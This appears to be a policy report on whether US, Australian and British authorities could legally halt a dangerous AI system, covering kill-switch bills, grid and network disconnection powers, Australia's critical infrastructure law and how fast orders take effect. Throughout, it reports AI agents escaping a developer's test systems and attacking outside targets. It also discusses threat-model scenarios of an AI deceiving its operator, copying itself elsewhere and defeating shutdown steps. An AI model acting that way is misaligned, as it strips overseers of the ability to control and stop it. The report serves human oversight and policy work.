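Two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, concluded that the existing powers are a poor fit and introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against the Anthropic models. It also says that current law doesn't require developers to maintain a working way to shut down their systems, and that the federal government lacks a "clear authority and process" for ordering a shutdown.

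Rep. Ted Lieu's bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, and suspend particular accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a complete shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A penalty of that size would give a large developer a much stronger reason to comply than California's $1,000.

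The technical duty is the more valuable half of the bill because nobody can install a reliable off switch on the day of a crisis. The same reasoning applies to the technical duty in Alex Sobel's British amendment.

The bill's sponsors presented it as an answer to the Hugging Face attack and the problems with Fable 5, but its shutdown power might not have applied to either. The power covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and one of the models involved was an unreleased prototype.

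The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Commerce acted, so it would have failed the revenue test unless officials could count income from earlier Claude models. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the bill's triggers as a loss of control, or unintended behavior that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A way around a model's safeguards that has not yet hurt anyone would not obviously meet either trigger.

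The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, comes closer to providing the power needed to halt training. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). "Development" should include training, and the bill wouldn't require a foreign link. But officials would have to show that the risk was imminent, and British ministers would face the same difficulty with "about to occur".

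California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025, doesn't let officials order a halt, but it requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. These reports could give a governor the evidence for an emergency proclamation. However, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control.

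Neither federal bill had become law by late November 2026. Lieu's was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though he hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January. House Democrats had just elected him chair of their caucus, which would put him in a better position to promote the bill if he had to reintroduce it.

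## Could officials cut the electricity or the network instead?

If a company defied a halt order, officials could try to have the electric utility cut power to its data center or have telecommunications companies disconnect it from the internet. No U.S. federal law clearly lets them do either to a single customer because of what its computers are running.

The most detailed study of this problem is *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper whose lead author, Jeff Colgan, is a political scientist at Brown University. It examines how American authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. It concludes that if officials decided tomorrow to cut the system's power, neither the federal government nor the states "could swiftly do so within the law".

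### The Brown paper and its ladder

Colgan and colleagues use RAND's definition of loss of control. They leave out misuse by a person and ordinary breakdowns, because in those cases the system has an owner whom officials can order to act. They consider only American authority, and only the sites that run models for users. Running a model takes much less compute than training one, so these sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot. Their findings are therefore about halting deployment, and some don't apply to training.

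The paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder with six steps:

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | The developer, or the company deploying the system | The system conceals what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it and revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The system has access that nobody knows about |
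| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, the building's operator | Many private companies have to act, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
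| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses compute abroad |

Cutting the power is the last resort because it is the least precise and most expensive response. Officials would need it only if every earlier response had failed. That could happen because the developer won't or can't act, because the system has turned the developer's own tools against it, or because nobody agrees in time that control has been lost.

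Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons a power shutdown could fail, including difficulty locating the system, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. They call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop". If private companies won't act voluntarily, they think the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts.

### Section 202(c): a power to keep electricity flowing

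Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which Congress passed in 1935, lets the Secretary of Energy order temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity, without notice or a hearing. The Secretary can use this power in wartime, or in an emergency that arises from a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity or "other causes". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*, the section gives the Energy Department "broad discretion to require almost any change" to how the electricity system operates, as long as the change is temporary.

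The statute mentions connections but not disconnections. A government lawyer could argue that directing the "delivery" of electricity includes directing it away from one customer, much as "allocate" in the Defense Production Act might include giving one user nothing. That argument would be strongest in a real shortage, when the electricity would go to somebody else, and weak if electricity was plentiful and officials only wanted to stop a program. In September 2026 a federal appeals court set aside an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open and called the section "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop" (Hayek, 2026, *Energy Department Orders PJM To Dispatch Units, Backup Power Through Mid-October*). Judges who read it that way are unlikely to conclude that it lets officials switch off computers.

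Congress has let the government withhold energy from users before, but under a different law. *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, describes how a 1917 statute gave President Wilson sweeping control over fuel during the First World War. The new Fuel Administration used this power to reduce consumption, including through "Heatless Mondays", when it barred the owners of certain buildings from heating them.

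Recent uses of section 202(c) come close to a data center shutdown. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., has repeatedly obtained orders in 2026 that let it tell data centers to switch to their backup generators. E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* describes the May order as permission to "curtail" data centers. A site running on its own generators does stop drawing from the grid, but its computers keep working. The order applied only to large users that had backup generation, according to TMIA's *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads*. To stop an AI system, officials would need to forbid the use of these generators, which the Energy Department has been ordering companies to turn on.

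If section 202(c) did allow officials to disconnect a data center, they could probably sign the order within a day. The Department of Energy issued its January order the same day PJM applied for it, according to the department's notice, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). The June order took three days, according to another of the department's notices. The department doesn't have to wait for an application, although it had never used this section without one before May 2025.

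### Section 215A: attacks on the grid

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, lets the Secretary of Energy order the emergency measures he judges necessary to protect or restore the grid's reliability. The president must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. The definition covers physical attacks, geomagnetic storms, electromagnetic pulses and malicious acts that use electronic communication, if they seriously threaten the reliability of critical parts of the grid. The danger can be imminent, so officials don't have to wait for a blackout. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it if the president confirms that the emergency continues.

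This law fits one kind of AI emergency quite well. If agents in a known data center were attacking power companies' control systems, the Secretary could order the local utility to disconnect that data center to protect the grid. The statute also lets him give orders to users of critical electric infrastructure, so he might be able to order the data center to shut down its own equipment. Lawyers could dispute whether an AI system acting on its own can commit a "malicious" act, since the word suggests human intent. Even so, Colgan and colleagues' conclusion about federal officials looks too strong for this case.

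Section 215A wouldn't apply if the agents were attacking hospitals or banks but not the grid, however many people were in danger. A break-in at a utility's billing department probably wouldn't be enough either, because it doesn't threaten the supply of electricity.

### The states, PJM and Texas

States regulate most of the terms on which utilities serve individual customers. A utility can normally disconnect a customer who doesn't pay or whose wiring is dangerous, but the standard terms of service don't cover dangerous software. A utility that cut off a data center without a legal order would risk an expensive lawsuit.

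In October 2026 this division of powers helped defeat a much milder plan. PJM wanted new data centers of 50 megawatts or more to be the first cut off during shortages unless they brought their own generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, rejected the plan because it would "intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates" and appeared to discriminate against large users, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. If PJM can't impose such terms to prevent a blackout, it probably lacks the authority to cut off a data center because of a model running inside it.

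Legislatures can authorize the disconnection of large electricity users, as Texas did in 2025 with Senate Bill 6. The law requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the grid operator have them disconnected when it would otherwise have to black out other customers. Texas didn't face PJM's problem because its main grid is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. The authority applies only in an electricity emergency, but the legislature could extend it to cover dangerous AI systems, and much of the switching equipment would already be in place.

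Some governors may not need a new law to cut a data center's power. California's governor has emergency powers broad enough to support an order telling a utility to disconnect one building. So Colgan and colleagues' claim that state officials couldn't act swiftly within the law is doubtful when the emergency affects California and comes from a data center there.

The legal obstacle to cutting the electricity is clearer when the data center and its victims are in different states. If AI agents in Virginia were shutting down hospitals in Ohio, Ohio's governor could proclaim an emergency but couldn't give orders to a Virginia utility, while Virginia's governor might have no emergency to proclaim. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) identifies this as a basic problem with the present rules, which don't provide for a computing facility that could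 suddenly endanger people thousands of miles away.

### Backup power

Data centers often keep running on backup power when they lose their grid connection, and Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which this happened. Equipment that protects a hospital's records during a storm would also keep a rogue agent running if the government cut the electricity. The Energy Department estimates that the country has 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, according to The National's *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026). Not all of it is at data centers, but one gigawatt is about what a city the size of Boston uses.

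Some data centers also generate their own power in normal operation. Malik's *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* describes sites that run on small gas engines, and gas turbines at xAI's Colossus facility in Memphis. To stop such a site from outside, officials would also have to cut off its gas, and they would need legal authority over another company to do that.

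If officials disconnected a site from the grid and also blocked fuel deliveries, its diesel generators would eventually run out of fuel, perhaps after a day or several days. That could be fast enough to stop a training run with two months left, but it is far too slow if AI agents are disrupting hospitals.

Another reason training may be more vulnerable to a power cut is that backup power for the whole cluster is less valuable than it is for a service that customers use all day, because a developer can restart an interrupted run from its saved weights. Microsoft has said that its AI site in Atlanta relies on a dependable grid supply and has no on-site generation for its AI chips. Cutting the power at a site like that should stop training at once.

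A sudden cut could also cause problems beyond the site. Malik reports that a large AI site's demand can already rise or fall within seconds by as much as a city uses, and that these swings strain generators and batteries and could destabilize the grid. A utility told to disconnect a gigawatt site would want to warn the grid operator first and, if possible, reduce the supply in stages. Staff on site could avoid much of this disruption by shutting the computers down in an orderly way.

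### Finding the right building

A utility can't disconnect a system that nobody has located, which would have been the problem in July 2026.

FERC did approve one part of PJM's plan, a registry of users that need 50 megawatts or more, with each site's location and details of its power supply. Officials could use it to find the largest data centers in the region quickly, but not to find out which tenant is running which model. A dangerous system on a few rented racks wouldn't appear in it. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point makes a similar point about AI that runs on laptops and phones as well as in data centers: "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

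Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order, and they limit their analysis to systems that can't do this quickly. No change to electricity law would remove that limit, although faster orders would help with slower systems.

### Section 706 and the network

If officials disconnected a data center from the internet, dangerous AI agents running there couldn't reach outside systems such as a hospital's, even if backup generators kept the machines on. Investigators could also examine the machines while they were running, whereas a power cut would erase their working memory.

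Cutting the network would be difficult in practice because large data centers usually have connections from several carriers, so that no single failure cuts them off. Officials would have to get every carrier to act, since one remaining connection might be enough. The data center's operator may be able to disconnect all the cables, but if it were cooperating, officials wouldn't need to compel the carriers.

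Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the federal law that comes closest to allowing a forced disconnection. It lets the president close radio stations after he proclaims a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency. He can close facilities for wire communication, which should include the fiber-optic cables that serve data centers, only if he proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States. Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

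With such a proclamation, the president could close "any facility or station for wire communication". The wording doesn't require him to shut down a whole network, so he could probably close only one data center's connections. Section 706 is therefore better suited than section 202(c) to cutting off a single customer, but he could use it this way only if there were a war or the threat of one. An American company losing control of its own agents wouldn't qualify. If nobody knew who had sent the agents, a president might reasonably suspect a hostile state, but he would lose that justification once investigators traced them to an American company. In an ordinary national emergency he would have only the radio power, which might cover a satellite link but not the cables that carry most of a data center's traffic.

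### Does the law matter most in middle-range cases?

The Brown paper's argument rests on a scenario in which a moderately dangerous AI system is running on hardware that officials can identify. Colgan and colleagues concede that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if a system threatened civilization.

In one example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed frontier model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data center space. Over several weeks, the system gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments. It also deceives the firm about its actions. The company that built the original model has no control over the adapted version or the machines it runs on.

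The legal gap is probably more serious in cases like this, because they are likely to happen more often than threats to civilization. The July attack was roughly like this, though less harmful. These cases may also offer the best chance to stop a system before it becomes much more dangerous. Officials who were afraid of breaking the law might wait until the harm was bad enough to excuse them, and by then a shutdown might no longer work.

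Officials also might not be able to ignore the law in an extreme crisis. A power company's employees would have to carry out the president's order, and they might ask whether it was lawful and who would pay if it turned out not to be. A clear statute would answer those questions in advance. It would also make it harder for a president to justify an unlawful shutdown by exaggerating the danger.

In this example, though, the gap in electricity law seems less serious than the gap in officials' power over data center operators. The operator can switch off one tenant's machines, including their backup supply, and leave other customers running. The firm that adapted the model has been deceived and has strong reasons to cooperate once it sees the evidence. A grid disconnection would matter only if both refused, and an operator that refused to switch off the machines would presumably also refuse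 to switch off its generators. A fast, enforceable order to the operator would be more useful to officials. That order should also protect the operator from being sued by its tenant, as section 707 of the Defense Production Act would.

Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could itself make every earlier shutdown step fail, by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise shut it down. That may be true, but a system that capable would be less likely to remain in one building that officials had identified. Cutting grid power is useful only against a system that can defeat every earlier step but cannot escape or keep its backup power on. Such systems may exist, but they are a narrow basis for rewriting electricity law.

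The court route that Colgan and colleagues prefer would let officials act directly against the operator. Heatmap News reports that they worry an order could take so long that the agent copies itself elsewhere. But judges can sometimes act quickly against harmful software. In April 2011 a federal judge in Connecticut let the Justice Department take over communications with Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and send those computers a command to stop running the malicious program. In that case, the government could accuse the people behind Coreflood of fraud. An order might be harder to obtain against a system whose owner intended no crime, and judges would have to decide whether an autonomous program's conduct was enough to justify one.

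### What the current proposals leave out

Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to carry out the decision. This criticism doesn't fully apply to Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut their models down. ITPro reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in September 2026, would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents. But the developer's off switch wouldn't help in the Brown example, because the developer has no control over the adapted model.

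Frazier argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide for California and to consider a kill switch for advanced systems, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026).

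That panel could usefully look at data center operators as well as developers. A law could require operators to keep a current list of their tenants and emergency contacts, and to be able to cut one tenant's grid power, backup power and network connections without shutting down the rest of the building. Operators would also need to rehearse the cutoff, since some of their customers may be hospitals.

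## Do these laws reach the data centers and companies that matter?

Australia's federal government can order a data center operator to stop doing something during an incident, and American federal officials have no clear equivalent. The Australian government can also give such an order to some companies whose sites are not on the law's list of assets. Critics are mostly right that the big AI sites aren't on that list, but they seem to be wrong that an order therefore couldn't reach those sites.

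### How a data center gets onto Australia's list

Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* protects essential services in 11 sectors of the economy, including energy, health care, finance, and data storage or processing. Within those sectors, it defines 22 classes of "critical infrastructure asset", such as hospitals with a general intensive care unit. Companies responsible for these assets have extra duties, which can include reporting cyber incidents and running a risk management program.

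Section 12F covers a data center only if its owner or operator provides data storage or processing commercially. The company must use the site "wholly or primarily" to serve government bodies or companies responsible for other listed assets, such as banks, and must know that it does. The service must also relate to "business critical data", which mainly means personal information about at least 20,000 people or information needed to run a listed asset.

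The charity Good Ancestors argued in *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure*, its December 2025 submission to an independent review of the Act, that these tests suit cloud storage but miss AI. If a data center mostly stores records for banks, its importance is easy to trace. But a general-purpose model may have millions of users, and banks and government departments may be a small share of them. The policy organization Global Shield Australia made the same complaint to the review. Nicholls also concluded in *Submission on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 review* that AI services fall outside the Act's explicit coverage.

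Good Ancestors' main example is a site that OpenAI and NEXTDC, an Australian data center company, plan to build in Sydney. It would draw 550 megawatts and cost A$7 billion. NEXTDC's chief executive says it will provide computing for government, finance, defense and other businesses. Good Ancestors thinks the site would probably still fall outside section 12F, because training a model is not a service to a bank or a government department, even if both later use the model.

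That reading is sound for the site as a whole, since OpenAI's own work could easily take up most of the chips. But part of the site might still qualify, because the Act's definition of an asset includes a single computer, system or facility. A hall reserved for the defense department could be listed on its own, though that wouldn't help officials halt a training run in another hall.

The charity's argument about data is weaker. The charity points out that an AI site may hold only model weights, which don't look like business critical data. But a company running a popular model also handles its users' conversations, which could easily include personal information about 20,000 people. The weakness of this argument makes little practical difference, because a site that fails the "wholly or primarily" test isn't on the list anyway.

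### The chip-rental scenario

Good Ancestors, a charity, imagines a foreign customer who rents chips at a Sydney data center, trains a model for cyberattacks and uses it against Australian financial institutions. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber and signals intelligence agency, traces the attacks to the data center, but the operator doesn't know which customer is responsible. The charity says the government could not use section 35AQ, the power to give action directions, to make the operator cut the customer off, because the data center isn't classified as critical infrastructure.

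Section 35AQ contradicts this. The Act allows action directions about a critical infrastructure asset or a "critical infrastructure sector asset", which is any asset that relates to one of the 11 sectors. A building where a company rents out computing power should relate to the data processing sector, even if it fails the tests in section 12F. The company must also own at least 10% of the asset, be able to control it through a smaller stake, or manage it. The Sydney operator would almost certainly qualify.

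The incident does have to affect a listed asset somewhere. The home affairs minister must personally be satisfied of four things:

- an incident has occurred, is occurring or is imminent
- it has affected a listed asset, or is likely to
- there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defense or national security
- no existing federal, state or territory regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response

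In the Sydney scenario, the listed asset would be a bank. The government's rules decide which banks count, but a serious attack on the financial system would presumably hit at least one of them. The fourth condition is less certain to be met, because if New South Wales could close the site under its own laws, the federal minister would have to explain why that wouldn't work well enough. British ministers have an easier test, because they can act even when unsure whether another law would be enough.

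The minister must then decide that the operator is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps, and that the order is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. An operator that can't tell which customer is attacking the banks is plainly "unable", but its ignorance makes the other conditions harder to meet. An order to end one malicious job isn't feasible if nobody can find the job, while an order to switch off the whole hall is feasible but harder to defend as proportionate. The minister could first let the head of the department demand information from the operator.

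A direction lasts for up to 20 days, and the minister can renew it. Disobeying one is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. If a direction would not be enough, the minister can authorize a request to the Signals Directorate to disconnect computers, delete programs or remove machines from the building. The prime minister and the defense minister must both agree to the request first. Police may use reasonable force against property to get the Directorate's staff inside.

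The Signals Directorate can step in only during a "cyber security incident", which the Act defines as involving access or interference by a "person" who isn't entitled to it. That definition fits the foreign customer in Sydney, but it fits less well if a developer's agents broke into a bank without anyone telling them to. Action directions don't have this problem because they require only an "incident".

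Good Ancestors also suggests that listing the data center would help officials learn who was renting the chips, because listed companies have to register "interest and control information". But the Act defines that as information about owners and others with a stake in the asset or influence over it. A customer who rents chips for a few weeks wouldn't normally appear in the register, so the operator of a listed site might know no more about who is renting its chips than the operator of an unlisted one.

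The charity is right that the government has much less power over an unlisted site before an incident. The operator doesn't have to report model theft or plan for a loss of control, so officials may know little about the site when they need to act. A precautionary halt would also be difficult, because the minister would first have to find that an incident was imminent. If tests in Sydney showed that a half-trained model could break into banks, that requirement would raise the same problem as "about to occur" in the British Act.

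The requirement that a listed asset be affected also excludes some serious dangers. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that coaches someone through making a biological weapon without breaching any computer. Ministers could use an action direction against the system only by arguing that an attack was imminent and likely to affect a listed asset, for instance by overwhelming hospitals.

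A company that trains models in its own building and sells no computing from it might also fall outside the wider category, because the data processing sector consists of businesses that provide storage or processing as a service. The NEXTDC campus probably wouldn't fall outside it for this reason, because NEXTDC would be supplying OpenAI commercially.

### Australia's other two powers

The National Emergency Declaration Act 2020 lets the federal government declare a national emergency, but a declaration mostly activates powers in other laws or relaxes the conditions for using them. It would make an action direction under the Act of 2018 slightly easier to justify without bringing in any more data centers. If the declared emergency covers the incident, the minister no longer has to find a risk of serious harm to the country. The incident must still affect a listed asset, and other regulation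 must still be inadequate.

Section 32 of the 2018 Act looks more promising for a precautionary halt because it doesn't require an incident. The minister can order a company to do or stop doing something if there is a risk of an act or omission "prejudicial to security". But the section covers only listed assets, so it doesn't reach the sites that Good Ancestors is worried about. The minister also needs an adverse security assessment of the company and must first try to negotiate in good faith. The company normally gets 28 days to comment, though the minister can shorten this in an emergency. The Act takes its meaning of "security" from the law governing ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency. That meaning mainly covers threats such as espionage, sabotage and foreign interference, so it is a poor fit for an honest developer losing control of its own model.

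The government began reforming this power in 2026. The independent review found that the Act needed major changes, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Independent review of the SOCI Act*. The Department of Home Affairs' first set of proposals would replace the formal security assessment with a looser duty to "obtain and consider" advice, and would relax the requirement that no other regulation could do the job. Good Ancestors' *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) supports both changes because they would let ministers act faster. Neither change would add data centers to the list. Wider coverage will probably come in later amendments, according to Mondaq's *Security Of Critical Infrastructure*.

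The department also proposed a power to restrict risky vendors across a whole sector or class of assets. The minister could presumably use it to order every listed bank and power company to stop using a particular model. That would halt only part of the model's deployment, but it would work wherever the developer was based, because the order would apply to Australian customers. Good Ancestors points out that the minister would need to know enough about the model to judge the risk, and wants developers to disclose their test results and report incidents.

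### Size, effect and the next amendment

The Australian minister can already add assets to the list without asking Parliament to change the Act, either by making rules or by privately declaring an asset critical. To add one by rules, the minister must be satisfied that it is critical to the country's stability, defense or security. A data center running a model that half the economy relied on would meet that test, but a training run would be hard to fit within it because training can be dangerous before anybody depends on the model.

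Other countries have avoided the "wholly or primarily" problem by using different criteria for data centers. Britain plans to use size. The UK Government's *Data centres* explains that sites above set thresholds will have to manage their risks under the supervision of Ofcom, the communications regulator. Good Ancestors describes these duties as already in force, but they depend on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Civil Contingencies Act has no list of assets, so British emergency regulations could cover a data center of any size.

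According to Good Ancestors, a 2024 amendment to Singapore's Cybersecurity Act covers digital services, including cloud services and data centers, whose disruption would affect a large number of the businesses or organizations that rely on them. Coverage doesn't depend on whether those customers include a bank or a ministry.

A size threshold covers training better than Singapore's approach does, because a 550-megawatt campus is large from the day it opens, whoever uses it. Singapore's approach is better for covering a popular AI service but could miss a secret training run. Both can miss a dangerous agent running on a few rented racks in a small building. Australia's action directions can apply to those racks once the agent attacks a listed asset, so the Australian law is broader in this respect than its critics suggest.

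Australia is considering size thresholds of its own. Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026) describes a plan that would exempt sites below 30 megawatts and put the heaviest duties on those above 100, which would include the NEXTDC campus. Most of the duties concern energy, water and jobs. The government also asked for views on conditions for frontier labs authorized to do large-scale training in Australia, such as reporting AI incidents. It aims to introduce the legislation in early 2027, according to PV Tech's *Australia to legally require large data centres to become net-generators*. If labs need authorization to train, Parliament could require them to agree in advance to pause when the government orders it. That would provide for a precautionary halt much more directly than adding the labs' buildings to the infrastructure list.

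Parliament has widened the Act's coverage before. In 2020 the Act put duties only on companies in electricity, gas, water and ports. The Department of Home Affairs' *Exposure Draft Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Bill 2020 Explanatory Document* (2020) proposed extending it to data storage and several other sectors, and Parliament later did so. The Australian Government's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* Act (2024) then added systems where companies responsible for listed assets keep business critical data. AI sites are missing because of how Parliament wrote the list, and it could add them with another amendment.

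Good Ancestors suggests a new subsection for data centers that train or run general-purpose models "intended for widespread use". Parliament would need to be careful with that phrase, because neither OpenAI's prototype in the July attack nor the attack model in the charity's own scenario was intended for release. Andrew Gee, an independent MP, proposed a different response on September 7, 2026. His bill would require shutdown mechanisms in certain advanced AI systems and pause the building of new AI data centers, but the Cowra Guardian (2026) reported that the House had not scheduled further debate on it.

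### When the company or its machines are abroad

Many of the models people use in Britain and Australia run on servers in the United States. Australia can't add those servers to its list of assets because the Act excludes assets abroad. But by its own terms the Act applies outside Australia, and its definition of an entity includes foreign companies. The exclusion also refers only to listed assets, not to the wider category of sector assets. Read literally, the Act might let the minister send an action direction to an American company about a server in Texas that was attacking a Sydney bank.

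The company's lawyers would reply that the Act covers only sectors of the Australian economy, and a server in Texas belongs to none of them. The government would have a fair answer if the company sold its model to Australians, but it would still struggle to enforce the order. American courts don't generally enforce other countries' criminal penalties, and Australian police can't enter a building in Texas. Officials couldn't use the Act to attack the server remotely, because the Act rules out offensive cyber action against whoever is responsible for the incident.

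Officials can do more inside their own country. British emergency regulations could require internet providers to block a model and hospitals to disconnect from it. In Australia, an action direction to a telecommunications company might do the same. A separate power in section 30EF of the Act would be too broad, because it can only make the company withdraw a service generally, not from a single customer.

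Blocking access to a model works best when the danger comes from people using it, or from hospital software that relies on it. It does little against agents that attack from other machines. For example, a national block on ChatGPT would not have stopped the agents that escaped from OpenAI's research systems in July 2026.

A government can also give orders to a foreign company's local staff and subsidiaries, and threaten its local property and income. This helps with a shutdown only if the local staff can switch something off, which sales staff usually can't. Britain is in a better position with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Engineers there may be able to stop work running on machines in other countries, although managers abroad could cut off their access first.

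Otherwise, officials have to ask the government of the country where the developer or the servers are. The Strategist recommends that Australia set up crisis contacts with other countries, especially the United States, and test them in exercises. Even if American officials wanted to help, they might find their own laws hard to use. If AI agents in Texas were attacking hospitals only in Australia, California's governor would have no emergency to proclaim, and the president would have no foreign threat to justify using his economic emergency powers.

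A country that hosts the developer can therefore do the most, because it can give orders to the people who control the weights, including the weights of unreleased models. Australia would have less power over OpenAI. It could stop the chips at the company's Sydney campus, but staff in San Francisco could resume the run elsewhere from saved weights. A country that only uses a model can restrict its use at home but can't stop its training. The Cabinet Office was right to point out this limit, but a new British law would have the same limit. Even the UK government's October 2026 clause on inspecting AI companies abroad would depend on those companies cooperating or having something to lose in Britain.

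Countries that only use frontier models can also lose access to them because of a decision made abroad. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that Britain's reliance on foreign technology gives other governments and companies "an effective kill switch" over its economy. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the suspension of Fable 5 in June supports his claim. An American order led Anthropic to cut off its British and Australian customers too.

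## How fast could an order take effect, and would companies comply or sue?

Officials who had decided to halt an AI system could usually issue the order within hours. Finding out what is happening and choosing a legal power have taken from a few days to several weeks in recent cases. A court challenge takes weeks at best and sometimes years, but most orders stay in force in the meantime.

### Deciding, issuing and defending an order

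The table shows how long each stage of five government orders took. Only the Fable 5 letter halted an AI system, but in every case a government used an unusual power at short notice.

| Order | Deciding | Issuing | Court challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of US steel mills, 1952 | Over three months of a known pay dispute | Hours | 21 days to a first ruling against it, 55 to the Supreme Court's |
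| Canada's measures against protest convoys, 2022 | Over two weeks of protests | About a day | 23 months to a first ruling |
| Order keeping Michigan's Campbell coal plant open, 2025 | About six weeks from the president's instruction to keep such plants running | Same day | Nearly 16 months to a ruling |
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, 2026 | Three days from an ultimatum, after months of dispute | Announced the same day, formal papers four days later | 27 days to a first ruling |
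| Fable 5 export letter, 2026 | At most three days from the model's release | Same day | No ruling before Commerce withdrew the order |

The argument that emergency laws are slow is mainly about how long officials take to decide. In all five cases, officials already knew whom to give orders to, and in the steel and coal cases they also knew their deadline. Commerce decided quickly on Fable 5 because it had a specific report about a named product. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, nobody knew for nine days whom to order to stop.

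An order takes longer to issue if the law requires other steps first. A British home secretary could issue one quickly by signing it, but a halt under the Defense Production Act might first require a change to the Commerce Department's shortage policy.

A new statute would save time mainly by settling the legal argument before a crisis and getting information to officials sooner. It wouldn't speed up the engineering, which took OpenAI nine days in July even without legal delays.

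### The steel mills: 55 days

On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Steelworkers were due to strike within a few hours, and Truman feared the strike would leave the army short of weapons. The companies obeyed under protest and went to court that night.

The next day, a judge refused to suspend the seizure. Another judge ruled against it on April 29, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills while the case continued. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the seizure was unlawful. The government gave the mills back, and the workers went on strike for about seven weeks.

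Truman had claimed the power to seize the mills under the Constitution, not under a statute. The Defense Production Act then allowed the requisition of property, but the government told the Court that the Act's procedure was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. The Court did not accept this as a reason to act without a statute.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion that later courts have adopted as the standard test of presidential power. It distinguishes three situations:

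- Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, and a challenger is likely to lose.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome depends on the circumstances.
- The president is acting against the expressed or implied will of Congress. His power is then at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him and that Congress can't take away.

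Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had already passed laws on seizing property, and Truman had not followed them. In 1947, Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes, but decided against it.

An AI halt under the Defense Production Act would belong in the first group if the Act's word "allocate" covers it. The company would argue that it doesn't, and that the president was therefore acting without authority. A president who sent federal agents to switch off a data center without citing any statute would be in a much weaker position. The company would point out that Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953.

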